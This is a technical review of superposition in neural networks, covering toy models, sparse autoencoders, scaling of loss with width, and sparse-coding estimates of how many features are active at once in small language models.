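# Measuring feature sparsity, importance and correlation in language models to test toy models of superposition

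## The toy model and the quantities it leaves unmeasured

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers pass on and transform. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often assume that a network holds information as features, which are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this token names a particular politician", each with its own direction in the space of activations. Large models seem to represent far more features than any of their layers has dimensions. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the directions overlap and the network can tolerate the resulting errors because most features are absent most of the time.

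The best-known support for the hypothesis comes from toy models, which are small, artificial networks whose features the experimenter knows in advance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, showed that such networks store more features than they have dimensions. How they do this depends on how often each feature occurs, how much it matters to the loss (the error that training reduces) and which features occur together. The researchers set these quantities by hand in the toy experiments. Nobody had measured them in a language model, and the researchers ended the paper by asking whether this was possible.

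### Features as directions

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and wrote with one in mind: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. It is also awkward for measurement, because the large network may not exist. In practice, researchers use the word more loosely to mean a property of the input that they assume the network represents, usually as a direction.

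Suppose feature i has direction W_i and currently takes the value x_i. The activation vector is then the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, and the simplest way to read feature i back is to take the dot product of that vector with W_i. This recovers x_i exactly if the directions are perpendicular and have unit length. But m dimensions allow only m mutually perpendicular directions, so when there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. An active feature then adds a false signal, called interference, to the readout of others. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions despite this interference. The tradeoff between feature count and interference improves in higher dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

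Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features are nearly always present, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged in a pentagon.

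When five feature directions form a regular pentagon and only one feature is active, with value 1, that feature's readout is 1. Its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, have readouts of 0.31 although they are inactive, and the other two features have readouts of −0.81. Replacing negative readouts with zero removes the −0.81s. Subtracting a constant from every readout first can also remove the 0.31s, and slightly longer directions make up for what the true signal loses. But when several features are active at once, their interferences add up, and no fixed correction works for every combination.

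*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses an example with two features in one dimension to show how much rarity helps. Each feature takes the value 1 with probability p, independently of the other, and the two point in opposite directions, so the network stores only their difference. A decoder that zeroes negative values reads both features correctly unless both are on, in which case they cancel and both look absent. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and ignores the other. For features that occur on one input in a hundred, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. A purely linear readout cannot achieve this, because it explains at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

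The square in 2p² assumes that the two features occur independently. If they always occurred together, they would cancel every time, and sharing a dimension would be worse than dropping one of the features.

### The ReLU output model

The pentagon comes from a network that Elhage and colleagues named the ReLU output model, after the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

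h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Its length shows what became of the feature, with a value near 1 for one that the network represents and near 0 for one that it has dropped. The vector b holds a bias for each feature. A negative bias cuts off small interference, while for a dropped feature a positive bias fills in the average value. Training minimises a weighted squared error:

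L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. Without the ReLU, the model learns only the m most important features and stores them without overlap, much as principal component analysis would. Superposition appears when the ReLU is added, because it filters the interference between features.

The inputs are synthetic. One can think of x as the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature, so the experiment tests whether a narrower layer can store and recover those activations. Each x_i is zero with probability S_i, the feature's sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the features are independent.

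This recipe assumes that features are rare, outnumber neurons and differ in importance. *Toy Models of Superposition* supports these assumptions with examples. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and language models store information about people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million. These examples are reasonable grounds for expecting some features to be very rare, but they do not give the distribution of feature frequencies.

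The experiments used parameter values chosen for convenience. Most runs gave all features the same sparsity. Importance fell geometrically, as 0.7^i for 20 features in 5 dimensions and as 0.9^i for 80 features in 20 dimensions. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls the uniform distribution of feature values arbitrary and treats an exponential or a power law as equally natural. In the experiments on dependence between features, the features in a set either always occurred together or never did, so they left out nearly all intermediate degrees of dependence.

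Frequency and importance affect the loss differently, though they are easy to confuse. The firing probability p_i = 1 − S_i is the chance that feature i is active. Dropping a rare feature adds about I_i p_i / 3 to the expected loss per input, so this increase depends only on the product of importance and frequency. But when feature j interferes with the readout of feature i, the expected loss grows with the frequency of j and the importance of i. Someone who measured only the product for each feature would know roughly how much leaving it out adds to the loss, but not which features can share space with little added loss.

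### Sparsity of a feature and sparsity of an input

In the toy model, S_i describes the sparsity of a single feature across many inputs. The active count E is the mean number of features active on one input, which equals the sum of the features' activation probabilities p_i. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) restates the toy model in terms of p_i and E, with equal importance for every feature. One of its settings has 10,000 features and E = 50, so each feature is active on one input in 200 on average.

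A feature's sparsity and E, the average number of features active on an input, don't determine each other. E is 50 for a hundred features that each fire on half of all inputs, and also for a million features that each fire once in 20,000. Even at a sparsity of 0.999, a million independent features would put a thousand active features into the average input, all interfering with one another. The two quantities are easier to confuse because compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a sparse vector from few measurements, defines sparsity by the number of nonzero entries in a vector. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that their own measure was the probability that an entry is zero.

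"Sparsity" is also used to describe how sparse autoencoders work, which are the tool most researchers now use to look for features.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to run the toy model backwards. The toy network squeezes a long list of mostly zero features into a short dense vector. An SAE starts from the short dense vector, an activation h taken from a layer of a real model, expands it into a long list a with few nonzero entries, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

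a = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The entries of a are the SAE's latents, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while limiting the number of active latents, either with a penalty or by keeping only the largest ones. The SAE's L0 is the mean number of active latents per token.

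L0 is a setting rather than a measurement of E. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) stresses that whoever trains an SAE has to choose its L0, directly in some designs and through the strength of the penalty in others. An SAE trained to have 50 active latents per token will have about 50, whatever the model is doing. The trainer also chooses the total number of latents. An early demonstration, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, and later dictionaries grew to millions. Many papers call these latents features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve "feature" for the concepts a latent may or may not capture, which is safer when the question is whether latents match features.

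Training an SAE doesn't compare its latents with the network's own features, since nobody has a list of those features. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and different sets of latents can do that well. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together. The reconstruction is also incomplete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment that replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, which raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Any frequency calculated from those latents leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

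An SAE estimates features by assuming that activations are sparse sums of directions. This assumption matters when sparsity is the quantity being tested.

### From the toy network to a real one

The toy analysis explains a learned arrangement as the one with the lowest loss, given the width, the number of features, their frequencies and importances, and their pattern of co-occurrence. The lowest-loss arrangement changes with the feature statistics. The five features in the plane went from two perpendicular directions to a pentagon when only their frequency changed. The explanation therefore applies to a language model only if its features have the kind of statistics the analysis assumed. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the toy network as a "model organism", a setting designed to encourage superposition. Finding superposition there proves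 that training can produce it. Whether training does so in a language model, and in which form, depends on the statistics of that model's features.

Importance poses an extra difficulty because the weight I_i has no direct counterpart in language models, which learn to predict the next token rather than to reconstruct their own features with small squared error. The nearest analogue that Elhage and colleagues offered is how much a feature could improve predictions if the network represented it accurately, and researchers have to decide how to measure this.

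"Toy Models of Superposition" offers some evidence from real networks, all of it about polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Its toy models contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single feature, as real networks do. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. The toy models predict this if features in later layers are rarer, which has not been measured. Polysemantic neurons also have other possible causes. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular features away from the neuron axes makes every neuron respond to several of them, even without superposition. They also describe experiments in which random initialisation produced polysemantic neurons in networks that had more neurons than they needed. The 2022 observations are compatible with the toy models' explanation, but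 they are weak evidence for it over the alternatives.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to generalise beyond the toy model, along with the coexistence of clean and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps the link they had found between superposition and adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that mislead a network). They were much less certain about the polygons and solids that features formed and the sudden jumps during training. They thought some of the geometry was "too elegant to be true" and had a good chance of being at least partly specific to the toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced core results, which confirms that the toy networks behave as described. The Redwood team added that the boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own look quite different under other activation functions.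 If changing the activation function can move these boundaries, a transformer's resemblance to the toy model is not enough to support quantitative predictions.

### The open questions of 2022

Elhage and colleagues left open whether anyone could estimate the feature importance curve or the feature sparsity curve of a real model. They wrote that these are "the most important properties for understanding the problem" if one takes the toy models seriously. They also asked how realistic the toy models are, how one could tell, and whether superposition would go away with enough scale.

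Whether superposition persists in larger models depends on the feature importance and sparsity curves. If importance falls steeply after some rank, a wide enough network could give a dimension to every feature that matters. If there is a long tail of rare and slightly useful features, extra width lets in more of them, and these share dimensions too. "Toy Models of Superposition" leans towards the long tail. It suggests that any given feature should eventually get a dedicated neuron, as long as the importance curve is not flat, but that a large fraction of the features in an arbitrarily large model could still be in superposition. Four years later, Shi and colleagues still list the question as open, because nobody has derived a general condition on the two curves. They also found no report, for any trained network, of how many features per dimension a decoder can recover from a stated list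 at a stated accuracy.

The 2022 paper discusses how to estimate the curves only in a parenthesis. One would probably train models of varying sizes, or with varying amounts of regularisation (a penalty that discourages activity), observe the loss and how sparsely the neurons fire, and try to infer something. This method doesn't need a list of features. If a wider model has room for features that a narrower one had to drop or crowd together, the rate at which loss falls with width carries information about them. But turning a curve of losses into a curve of frequencies requires a theory of how superposition produces loss, and the available theory comes from the toy model, whose realism is in doubt. SAEs avoid that dependence but rely on their own assumption of sparsity, so an estimate that both methods agreed on would deserve more trust than one from either alone. Guo and colleagues worked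 out how loss in the toy model depends on width and data statistics, but they still describe measuring the statistics of natural language in this indirect way as a possibility that their results open.

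## What the theory predicts from frequency, importance and correlation

Measured feature statistics can test the toy analysis only if its predictions are precise enough to be proved wrong. The smallest toy model with more features than dimensions gives one such prediction.

### Two features in one dimension

Take two features and a hidden layer with a single dimension, and leave out the biases. If the network stores only feature 1, it reads that feature perfectly and always reads feature 2 as zero. With active values again uniform between 0 and 1, the expected loss is

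cost of dropping feature 2 = I_2p_2 / 3

The alternative is to store the features as opposites, so that the hidden value is x_1 − x_2 and errors occur only when both features are active. Suppose x_1 is then the larger value. Feature 1 reads x_1 − x_2, which is too low by x_2. Feature 2 reads zero, which is also too low by x_2. Both errors equal the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6 if the values are independent. With p_12 for the chance that both features are active,

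cost of sharing = (I_1 + I_2)p_12 / 6

Since p_12/p_2 is the probability that feature 1 is active given that feature 2 is, sharing beats dropping feature 2 when

P(1 active | 2 active) < 2I_2 / (I_1 + I_2)

The frequency of feature 2 cancels out, because making feature 2 rarer reduces the loss from dropping it and the loss from sharing equally. The outcome depends on how often feature 1 is active when feature 2 is, and on their relative importance.

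Suppose that feature 1 marks text about football and is active on 1% of tokens, and that feature 2 is a tenth as important. The threshold is then 0.18. If feature 2 represents a chemical compound unrelated to football, feature 1 is active on 1% of feature 2's occurrences, and sharing leads to about an eighteenth as much loss as dropping. If feature 2 represents a goalkeeper and 90% of its occurrences are in text about football, sharing leads to about five times as much loss as dropping. The two cases can have identical frequencies and importances, so they can't be distinguished from a list of every feature's frequency and importance.

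Sharing must also beat dropping feature 1, which requires P(2 active | 1 active) < 2I_1/(I_1 + I_2). This always holds when feature 1 is more important than feature 2, because the right-hand side then exceeds 1.

The number 2 in these thresholds comes from the uniform distribution of values. It is 1 in the example by Shi and colleagues, where active features always have the value 1, and 4 for exponentially distributed values, because the smaller of two such values tends to be much smaller than a typical one. A precise test therefore has to measure both how often a feature fires and how its values are distributed when it does.

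*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of how neurons in language models encode features, distinguishes two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when an active feature disturbs the readout of an inactive one. Its probability and the benefit of representing a feature are both proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active, so rarity does not change the balance between them. Simultaneous interference occurs only when both features are active. For independent features, only this kind shrinks relative to the benefit as features get rarer, so it mostly determines whether superposition is worthwhile. Mutually exclusive features never interfere simultaneously, however common they are.

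The network can also merge the features by giving both the weight 1/√2, so that each readout is their average. Suppose they have importance 1 and the same frequency p, and that a fraction c of each feature's occurrences coincides with the other's. Merging then gives an expected loss of p(1/3 − c/4), while storing them as opposites gives pc/3, so merging is better when c is above 4/7, or about 57%. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom McGrath reported an exact calculation for this bias-free network and found such a "confused feature" regime for independent features that are both important and often active. For independent features, c equals p, so merging is better than storing them as opposites when each is active on more than about 57% of inputs.

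### Ignored, shared or dedicated

Elhage and colleagues mapped which features a network stores by training networks with two features and one hidden dimension over a grid of settings. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1, varied the importance of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10, and varied the firing probability of both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the network stores only feature 1, stores only feature 2, or stores both in opposite directions. Calculating the exact losses of these three arrangements gave a similar diagram. At the boundaries the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly.

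The inequalities above give the approximate boundaries. For independent features with the same firing probability p, sharing is better when I_2/I_1 lies between p/(2 − p) and (2 − p)/p. This range is 1/3 to 3 at p = 0.5 and 1/19 to 19 at p = 0.1, which is wider than the whole range of importance in the 2022 diagram. Biases shift the boundaries for common features but have little effect for rare ones.

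With three features in two dimensions, the third feature can also have a dimension to itself while the other two share one. So whether a feature shares a dimension depends on the statistics of all the other features.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to many features by treating dimensions as a budget. They defined the capacity of feature i as

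C_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a direction perpendicular to all others and falls as others overlap it. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. At the lowest loss, one more unit of capacity would reduce the loss equally for all features that share dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity is worth more than this common rate even when the feature is almost fully represented. It gets nothing if even the first bit of capacity is worth less. Sharing is possible only if capacity has diminishing returns.

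To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Its features are independent and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. They share dimensions only if their kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature's value, is above 3. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a variable that is usually zero. Let λ be the importance above which a feature gets its own dimension. When k > 3, the network does not represent features with importance below 2λ/(k − 1), and features with importance between that value and λ share dimensions.

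Features thus share dimensions over a range of importance that spans a factor of (k − 1)/2. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are normally distributed with mean zero, its kurtosis k is 3/p. For features active on 1% of inputs, k is 300, so features that differ in importance by a factor of up to about 150 can all be in superposition. These thresholds are specific to the squaring model, but the ReLU model predicts the same order, in which the most important features get dedicated dimensions, an intermediate group shares dimensions, and the rest are not represented.

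### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues had already defined capacity, which they called feature dimensionality. They measured it in networks with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 hidden dimensions, and varied the sparsity from run to run. As features became sparser, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed close to 1 and then close to 1/2 over wide ranges, rather than falling smoothly.

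The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape. Features in opposite pairs have a dimensionality of 1/2, those in triangles 2/3, in tetrahedra 3/4, in pentagons 2/5, and in square antiprisms (eight points in three dimensions) 3/8. The network splits its space into small perpendicular subspaces and arranges a few features in each, so features in different subspaces do not interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an opposite pair, so their dimensionalities are 2/3 and 1/2 rather than 3/5 each. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives this pattern mathematically, showing that under its assumptions every feature must lie in only one of these subspaces, and the features within each subspace spread out evenly.

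These fractions make a poor test of the theory in a real network because they depend on the activation function and on training. The squaring model of Scherlis and colleagues, for example, has one large block of overlapping features instead of many small ones. To study the effect of training, Neubauer and Assis trained networks with six features and two dimensions at a range of sparsities, using 200 random seeds for each of two starting arrangements. The best solution they found was a hexagon at sparsities of 0.964 and above, a pentagon at 0.938 and various four-cornered shapes at 0.811. Networks that started from a random four-cornered shape seldom reached the hexagon and often left one or more features unrepresented. Even in a toy network, then, a shape that differs from the prediction can mean that training stopped short of the optimum, not that the predicted optimum was wrong.

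### Unequal and correlated features

The fractions come from identical features, which no language model has. To test the effect of unequal frequencies, Elhage and colleagues took five features that formed a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed the frequency of one. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature was dropped. In two dimensions, a modest difference in frequency can therefore determine whether the network represents a feature.

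In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) gave each feature a different frequency. With five features in two dimensions, no network represented all five, and many represented about three. In networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions, the norm of W, a rough indicator of how many features a network represents, was 7.55 for equal frequencies and at most 6.6 for unequal ones. This comparison is hard to interpret because Jain doesn't say whether the mean number of active features was the same in both cases.

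Jain also found that when all features were equally important, the networks dropped the most frequent ones, although dropping a frequent feature should increase the loss more. The bias may explain this, because it lets the network output a dropped feature's average value. The error from dropping the feature is then its variance, p/3 − p²/4, instead of p/3. This error rises to 1/9 at p = 2/3 and then falls to 1/12 for a feature that is always on. A very frequent feature also interferes with any feature that shares its dimension. Commenters on the post suggested both effects. The rule that networks represent frequent features first therefore applies only to features that are absent from most inputs.

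For co-occurring features, Elhage and colleagues found an order of preference:

- If there is room, features that occur together get perpendicular directions. With two sets of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole held twice as many features as dimensions.
- If there is less room, features that occur together lie side by side.
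- If there is too little room even for that, the network merges them into one direction, their principal component.
- Features that never occur together share a dimension as opposites.

Frequency affects whether correlated features merge. With three co-occurring pairs in two dimensions, the network kept all six features apart while each was active on up to about 5% of inputs. As frequency rose, one pair merged, then another, and above about 25% all three had merged. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explores how overlap between correlated features can also help the network reconstruct them. Unlike random placement, superposition predicts that the angle between two directions should depend on how often their features co-occur.

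### How loss falls with width

Predictions about the total loss can be tested without a list of features, unlike predictions about angles, and they can cover thousands of features at once. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the ReLU output model with up to 10,240 equally important features and measured how its loss fell with width. They mostly used frequencies that follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^(−a), where i is the feature's frequency rank. The frequency exponent a describes how steeply frequency falls from the most common features to the rarest.

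Weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, controlled the degree of superposition. Strong weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to zero, so the network represents only the most frequent features (weak superposition). Negative weight decay pushes every vector towards length 1, so the network represents all features, with overlaps (strong superposition).

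In the weak regime, loss comes from the features that are missing. If the network represents the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest, its loss is proportional to the summed frequency of the rest:

L ∝ Σ_{i>m} i^(−a) ≈ m^(−(a−1)) / (a − 1)

If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent a > 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, loss falls as a power of width, with a width exponent of a − 1. With a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The trained networks' losses were close to this prediction but slightly higher, because the networks did not represent exactly the most frequent features. For feature frequencies that did not follow a power law, the loss did not follow one either.

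In the strong regime, no feature is missing and loss comes from interference. The squared error that feature j causes in the readout of feature i is proportional to the square of their overlap, W_i · W_j. Geometry limits how small these squares can be. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, their average is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which tends to 1/m when n is much larger than m. If training gets close to this limit, loss falls as 1/m whatever the feature frequencies, and doubling the width halves it. In the largest toy networks, the measured width exponents were 1.01 for frequencies that fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 for a power law with a = 1.2, and 0.89 for frequencies that fell linearly.

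Very steep frequency curves change the result. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all have the same minimal overlap, so roughly the m²/2 most frequent features can have nearly ideal directions while the rest crowd together. The summed frequency of the crowded features falls as m^(−2(a−1)). Liu and colleagues found that the width exponent in their experiments was about

max{1, 2(a − 1)}

so it stays near 1 up to a = 1.5 and then rises. They describe this rule as an observation, and the reasoning behind it has a gap. If the loss were a fixed sum of two terms, one falling as m^(−1) and the other as m^(−2(a−1)), the slower one would dominate at large widths and the exponent would be the smaller of the two numbers. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the balance between frequent and rare features as a grows, but they have not derived this. Their scan over a used widths from 10 to 100,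 which leaves open whether the steeper slopes continue in much wider networks.

A width exponent alone does not identify the regime. An exponent of 1 fits both strong superposition with any a up to about 1.5 and weak superposition with a = 2. Using the exponents that Liu and colleagues estimated for language models as evidence of strong superposition therefore requires an independent estimate of a. The exponent is also a poor guide to the active count E. With a = 1, raising E from 1 to its maximum of about 7.5 increased the loss roughly in proportion but left the exponent near 1.

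### The width at which every feature fits

Liu and colleagues chose the regime by setting the weight decay, so their results don't show which regime a given set of features would produce. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model without weight decay and varied the width. With narrow layers, the features split into a group that was represented and a group whose vectors nearly vanished, although all features had the same frequency and importance. As the layer widened, the represented group grew until it included every feature. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so the two regimes differ in whether any features are left out.

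Comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of keeping it shows roughly where the transition occurs. In these experiments, active values were uniform between 0 and 2, with mean square 4/3 and variance 1/3. Each of the n features was active with probability E/n, so dropping one costs about

(4/3) · E/n

If the network keeps the feature, the E other active features disturb its readout. Each contributes a squared value of 4/3 on average times a squared overlap of about 1/m, so the variance of the noise is about (4/3)E/m. Most features are inactive at any moment, and a negative bias has to keep noise from making them look active. The best cutoff is about √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations of the noise, where log is the natural logarithm. The same bias also lowers the readout when the feature really is active. A longer feature vector corrects part of that shortfall, but it cannot fit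 weak and strong activations at once, and about a quarter of the squared shortfall remains. Multiplying this remaining error by the probability that the feature is active gives the cost of keeping it:

(2/3) · (E²/(nm)) · log(n/E)

The two costs are equal when m is half of E log(n/E). But every feature that the network keeps also adds noise to all the others, which doubles the width needed. The critical width is therefore about

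m* ≈ E log(n/E)

For 10,000 features with E = 50, the formula gives a critical width of 265, and the trained networks represented every feature at widths of 350 and above. When Guo and colleagues varied E and divided the width by E log(n/E), the transitions occurred at about the same rescaled width. The constant multiplying E log(n/E) is less reliable. In the experiments, more variable feature values lowered the critical width, whereas the formula implies that they raise it. A numerical version of the theory correctly predicted the decrease.

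Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and the loss is proportional to E and hardly changes with m. Well above the critical width, most of the loss comes from interference, and the loss falls as 1/m and grows roughly as E².

The number of features, n, matters much less than the number active at once, because n appears only inside the logarithm. If the formula applied to a layer 4,096 dimensions wide, the layer could represent a million equally frequent, independent features as long as no more than about 545 were active on an average input. Having a billion features would lower that limit only to about 270. A rough estimate of E would therefore be more useful for identifying the regime than a precise count of features.

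Unequal frequencies raise the critical width, because the network represents the rarest features last. The n/E in the logarithm is one divided by the firing probability, which suggests that rarer features come last because they need a stricter cutoff, and a stricter cutoff distorts the readout more. Unequal frequencies also lower the loss, because frequent features get a larger share of the space and have less interference. This description holds for frequency exponents a up to about 1. At a = 2, vector lengths fell continuously with rank, and no boundary separated represented features from dropped ones.

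The results on critical width and on weak superposition therefore apply to different kinds of data. The formula for m* assumes that many features are active at once and that a is at most about 1, while the width exponent a − 1 requires a above 1. No firing probability can exceed 1, so a pure power law with a = 1.2 allows at most about 5.6 active features on an average input, and one with a = 1.5 allows at most 2.6. A language model could have both a steep frequency curve and many active features only if the curve flattened among the most frequent features. Researchers therefore need to measure the frequencies of the most common features as well as those of the rare ones.

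Correlation also shifts the transition. Guo and colleagues kept all features interchangeable but made the number of active features vary more between inputs than it would if the features were independent. This raised the critical width, and above the transition it also raised the loss. The critical width therefore depends on the variance of the number of active features as well as the mean. Their set-up had no groups of related features, such as features of one topic, so it does not show how topics would shift the transition.

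### What measurements could contradict

| Prediction | Statistics needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two features share a dimension as opposites only if they rarely occur together, with a stricter limit the more their importances differ | Co-occurrence and relative importance of pairs; angles between their directions | Opposite directions for features that often occur together |
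| The most important features get their own dimensions, an intermediate group shares and the rest are missing; rarity widens the group that shares (Elhage and colleagues; Scherlis and colleagues) | Importance, firing probability and distribution of values for each feature | Dedicated dimensions for unimportant features while equally rare but more important ones share |
| Features that occur together are perpendicular, side by side or merged, depending on the room available; mutually exclusive ones are opposites (Elhage and colleagues) | Co-occurrence across many pairs; angles between directions | Angles unrelated to co-occurrence |
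| In weak superposition, the width exponent is a − 1 for a > 1 (Liu and colleagues) | Frequency exponent; loss at several widths; evidence that rare features are missing | A different exponent in models that do lack the rare features |
| In strong superposition, the width exponent is about 1 up to a = 1.5 and about 2(a − 1) beyond (Liu and colleagues) | Frequency exponent; loss and squared overlaps at several widths | An exponent far from 1 with a below 1.5, or squared overlaps that do not fall as 1/m |
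| A network represents every feature once its width exceeds roughly E log(n/E), or somewhat more if frequencies are unequal (Guo and colleagues) | Mean and variance of the active count; rough number of features; frequency curve | Many missing features far above this width, or none missing far below it |

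## Estimating how many features are active at once

Even a rough estimate of the active count E would help place a language model in one regime or the other. E is hard to estimate because an activation is a single vector, so researchers have to infer the feature directions and the count together.

### A first attempt with sparse coding

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, made the first direct attempt. They used sparse coding, a technique older than SAEs that also learns a dictionary of directions but has no encoder, and instead solves for the coefficients of each activation separately. Put N activations into the columns of a matrix X. Sparse coding then looks for a dictionary Φ, with columns of length 1, and a matrix α of non-negative coefficients that minimise

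L(Φ, α) = (1/N) (‖X − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all coefficients, weighted by λ, which determines how strongly the method favours few, small coefficients. The algorithm alternates between updating the directions by gradient descent, with the coefficients fixed, and recomputing the coefficients greedily. For each activation, it picks the direction with the largest dot product, uses that dot product minus λ/2 as the coefficient, and subtracts the direction scaled by this coefficient from the activation. It repeats this on what remains until no direction would get a positive coefficient.

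A decomposition of this kind still has to be turned into a count. Deng and colleagues wanted a measure that stays the same when all activations are scaled up, changes little when the activations change little, and comes out near k for data with k fully active features. They compared four:

- **Non-zero entries:** the mean number of non-zero coefficients per activation.
- **Final loss:** the value of L when training ends.
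- **Average coefficient norm:** the mean sum of an activation's coefficients, divided by the mean of its largest coefficient.
- **Normalised loss:** the final loss divided by λ times the mean largest coefficient.

Counting non-zero coefficients overestimated the number of active features on synthetic data. A coefficient of 0.001 adds as much to the count as a coefficient of 1, and the algorithm probably uses many small coefficients to fit the remaining error, since the learned directions never match the true ones exactly and the data contain noise. The final loss can't be compared between models or layers because it depends on the scale of the activations.

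The average coefficient norm avoids both problems, because small coefficients contribute little to it and the division removes the scale. The normalised loss includes the reconstruction error as well as this norm, so a decomposition can't look sparse merely because it leaves out part of the activation. The two measures are equal when the reconstruction is perfect. Deng and colleagues found the normalised loss more stable and used it for their main results on language models.

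### The check on synthetic data

To test the measures, Deng and colleagues generated 256-dimensional vectors from 1,024 features, each represented by a random direction. Each feature was active with probability *a*/1,024, so an average of *a* features were active at once, and active features took values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They added a little noise and fitted a dictionary of 2,048 directions to 16,384 of these vectors. The normalised loss and the average coefficient norm followed the true sparsity closely up to about 20, then flattened.

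However, a reading of 20 corresponds to about 40 active features, which is where the measures flattened. Active values average one half here, so Deng and colleagues took a/2 as the correct reading. By that standard, even a perfect count of non-zero entries would be twice the correct reading, which may partly explain why that count performed poorly.

The conversion factor of two holds only if feature values are uniformly distributed. Suppose instead that exactly 40 features are active and their values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The coefficients then sum to 40 on average and the largest averages about 4.3, so the average coefficient norm is about 9. Converting a coefficient norm measured in a language model into a number of features therefore requires the distribution of feature values, which Deng and colleagues did not know.

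They also tried the measures on three kinds of data that sparse sums of directions describe poorly: Gaussian noise, vectors with random directions and very uneven lengths, and vectors whose entries are all plus or minus a constant. Both normalised measures were clearly higher for all three than for the sparse data. The number of non-zero entries did not separate the vectors of uneven length from the sparse data, and the final loss did not separate the Gaussian ones. A low normalised loss is therefore evidence against some alternatives to sparse features.

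### Readings from small language models

Deng and colleagues first applied the normalised loss to token embeddings, where a model stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary. They covered four sizes of BERT (an early Google model that fills in missing words), three TinyStories models (small models trained on children's stories), and GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. The dictionaries explained over 90% of the variance. In every model, the normalised loss was far below that of a standard Gaussian distribution and within the range where it had been accurate on synthetic data. Larger embeddings had more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the embedding size.

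Some of the directions were easy to interpret. The three largest components of GPT-2's embedding of "season" corresponded to television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

These results support the idea that embeddings are sparse, but they don't give E as the toy model defines it. An embedding table contains each token once, so a rare word has as much influence on the average as "the". The vectors also carry no context, and much of what a model represents comes from context. The Gaussian baseline is also weak. It spreads evenly over all dimensions, while real embeddings may concentrate in some of them. Vectors in fewer dimensions need fewer coefficients whether or not they contain features. A Gaussian with the same covariance as the embeddings would have been a stricter comparison.

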